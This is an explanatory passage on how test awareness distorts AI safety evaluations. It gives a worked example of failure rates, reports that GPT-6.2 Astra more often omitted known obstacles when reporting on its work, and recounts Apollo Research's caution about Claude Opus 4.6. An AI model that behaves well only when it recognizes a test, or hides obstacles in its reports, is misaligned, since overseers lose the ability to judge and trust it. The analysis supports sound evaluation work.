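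Recognition can produce an apparent improvement without any change in how the model treats users. Let q be the share of test cases that the model recognizes, a its failure rate on those cases and b its failure rate on the rest. The measured rate is

qa + (1 − q)b

Suppose that the old and new models both fail 2 percent of the time when they recognize a test and 20 percent of the time when they don't. If the old model recognizes 40 percent of the cases as tests, its measured failure rate is 12.8 percent. If the new one recognizes 70 percent, its rate is 7.4 percent. The score improves by more than 5 points, even though the new model is no safer when it doesn't recognize a test. Recognizing tests could also raise the measured failure rate, for example if a model answers a harmful request because it assumes that a test can't hurt anyone.

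OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, though it more often failed to mention known obstacles when reporting on its work. Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenge to grow. GPT-6.2 Astra's higher awareness of being tested makes the stable scores less reassuring, but it doesn't show that behaviour outside tests got worse. To show that, we would need to know how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour.

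Evaluators can compare cases in which the model's written reasoning mentions being tested with cases in which it doesn't. This comparison helps only if test awareness appears in the written reasoning, and Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6 Astra could be aware of a test without mentioning it. The two groups may also differ in other ways, since obviously artificial scenarios are easier to recognize as tests. Tests built from real user requests should be harder to recognize, and providers can check whether failure rates in those tests match the rates in actual traffic.

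According to the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, quoted in a forum post by Ivanov, Apollo Research found no egregious misalignment in preliminary tests of the model. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think the results provided much evidence. A report on such a test could be similarly cautious: "The evaluators saw no serious misbehaviour, but the model often recognized the test, so they could not tell how it would behave in ordinary use."
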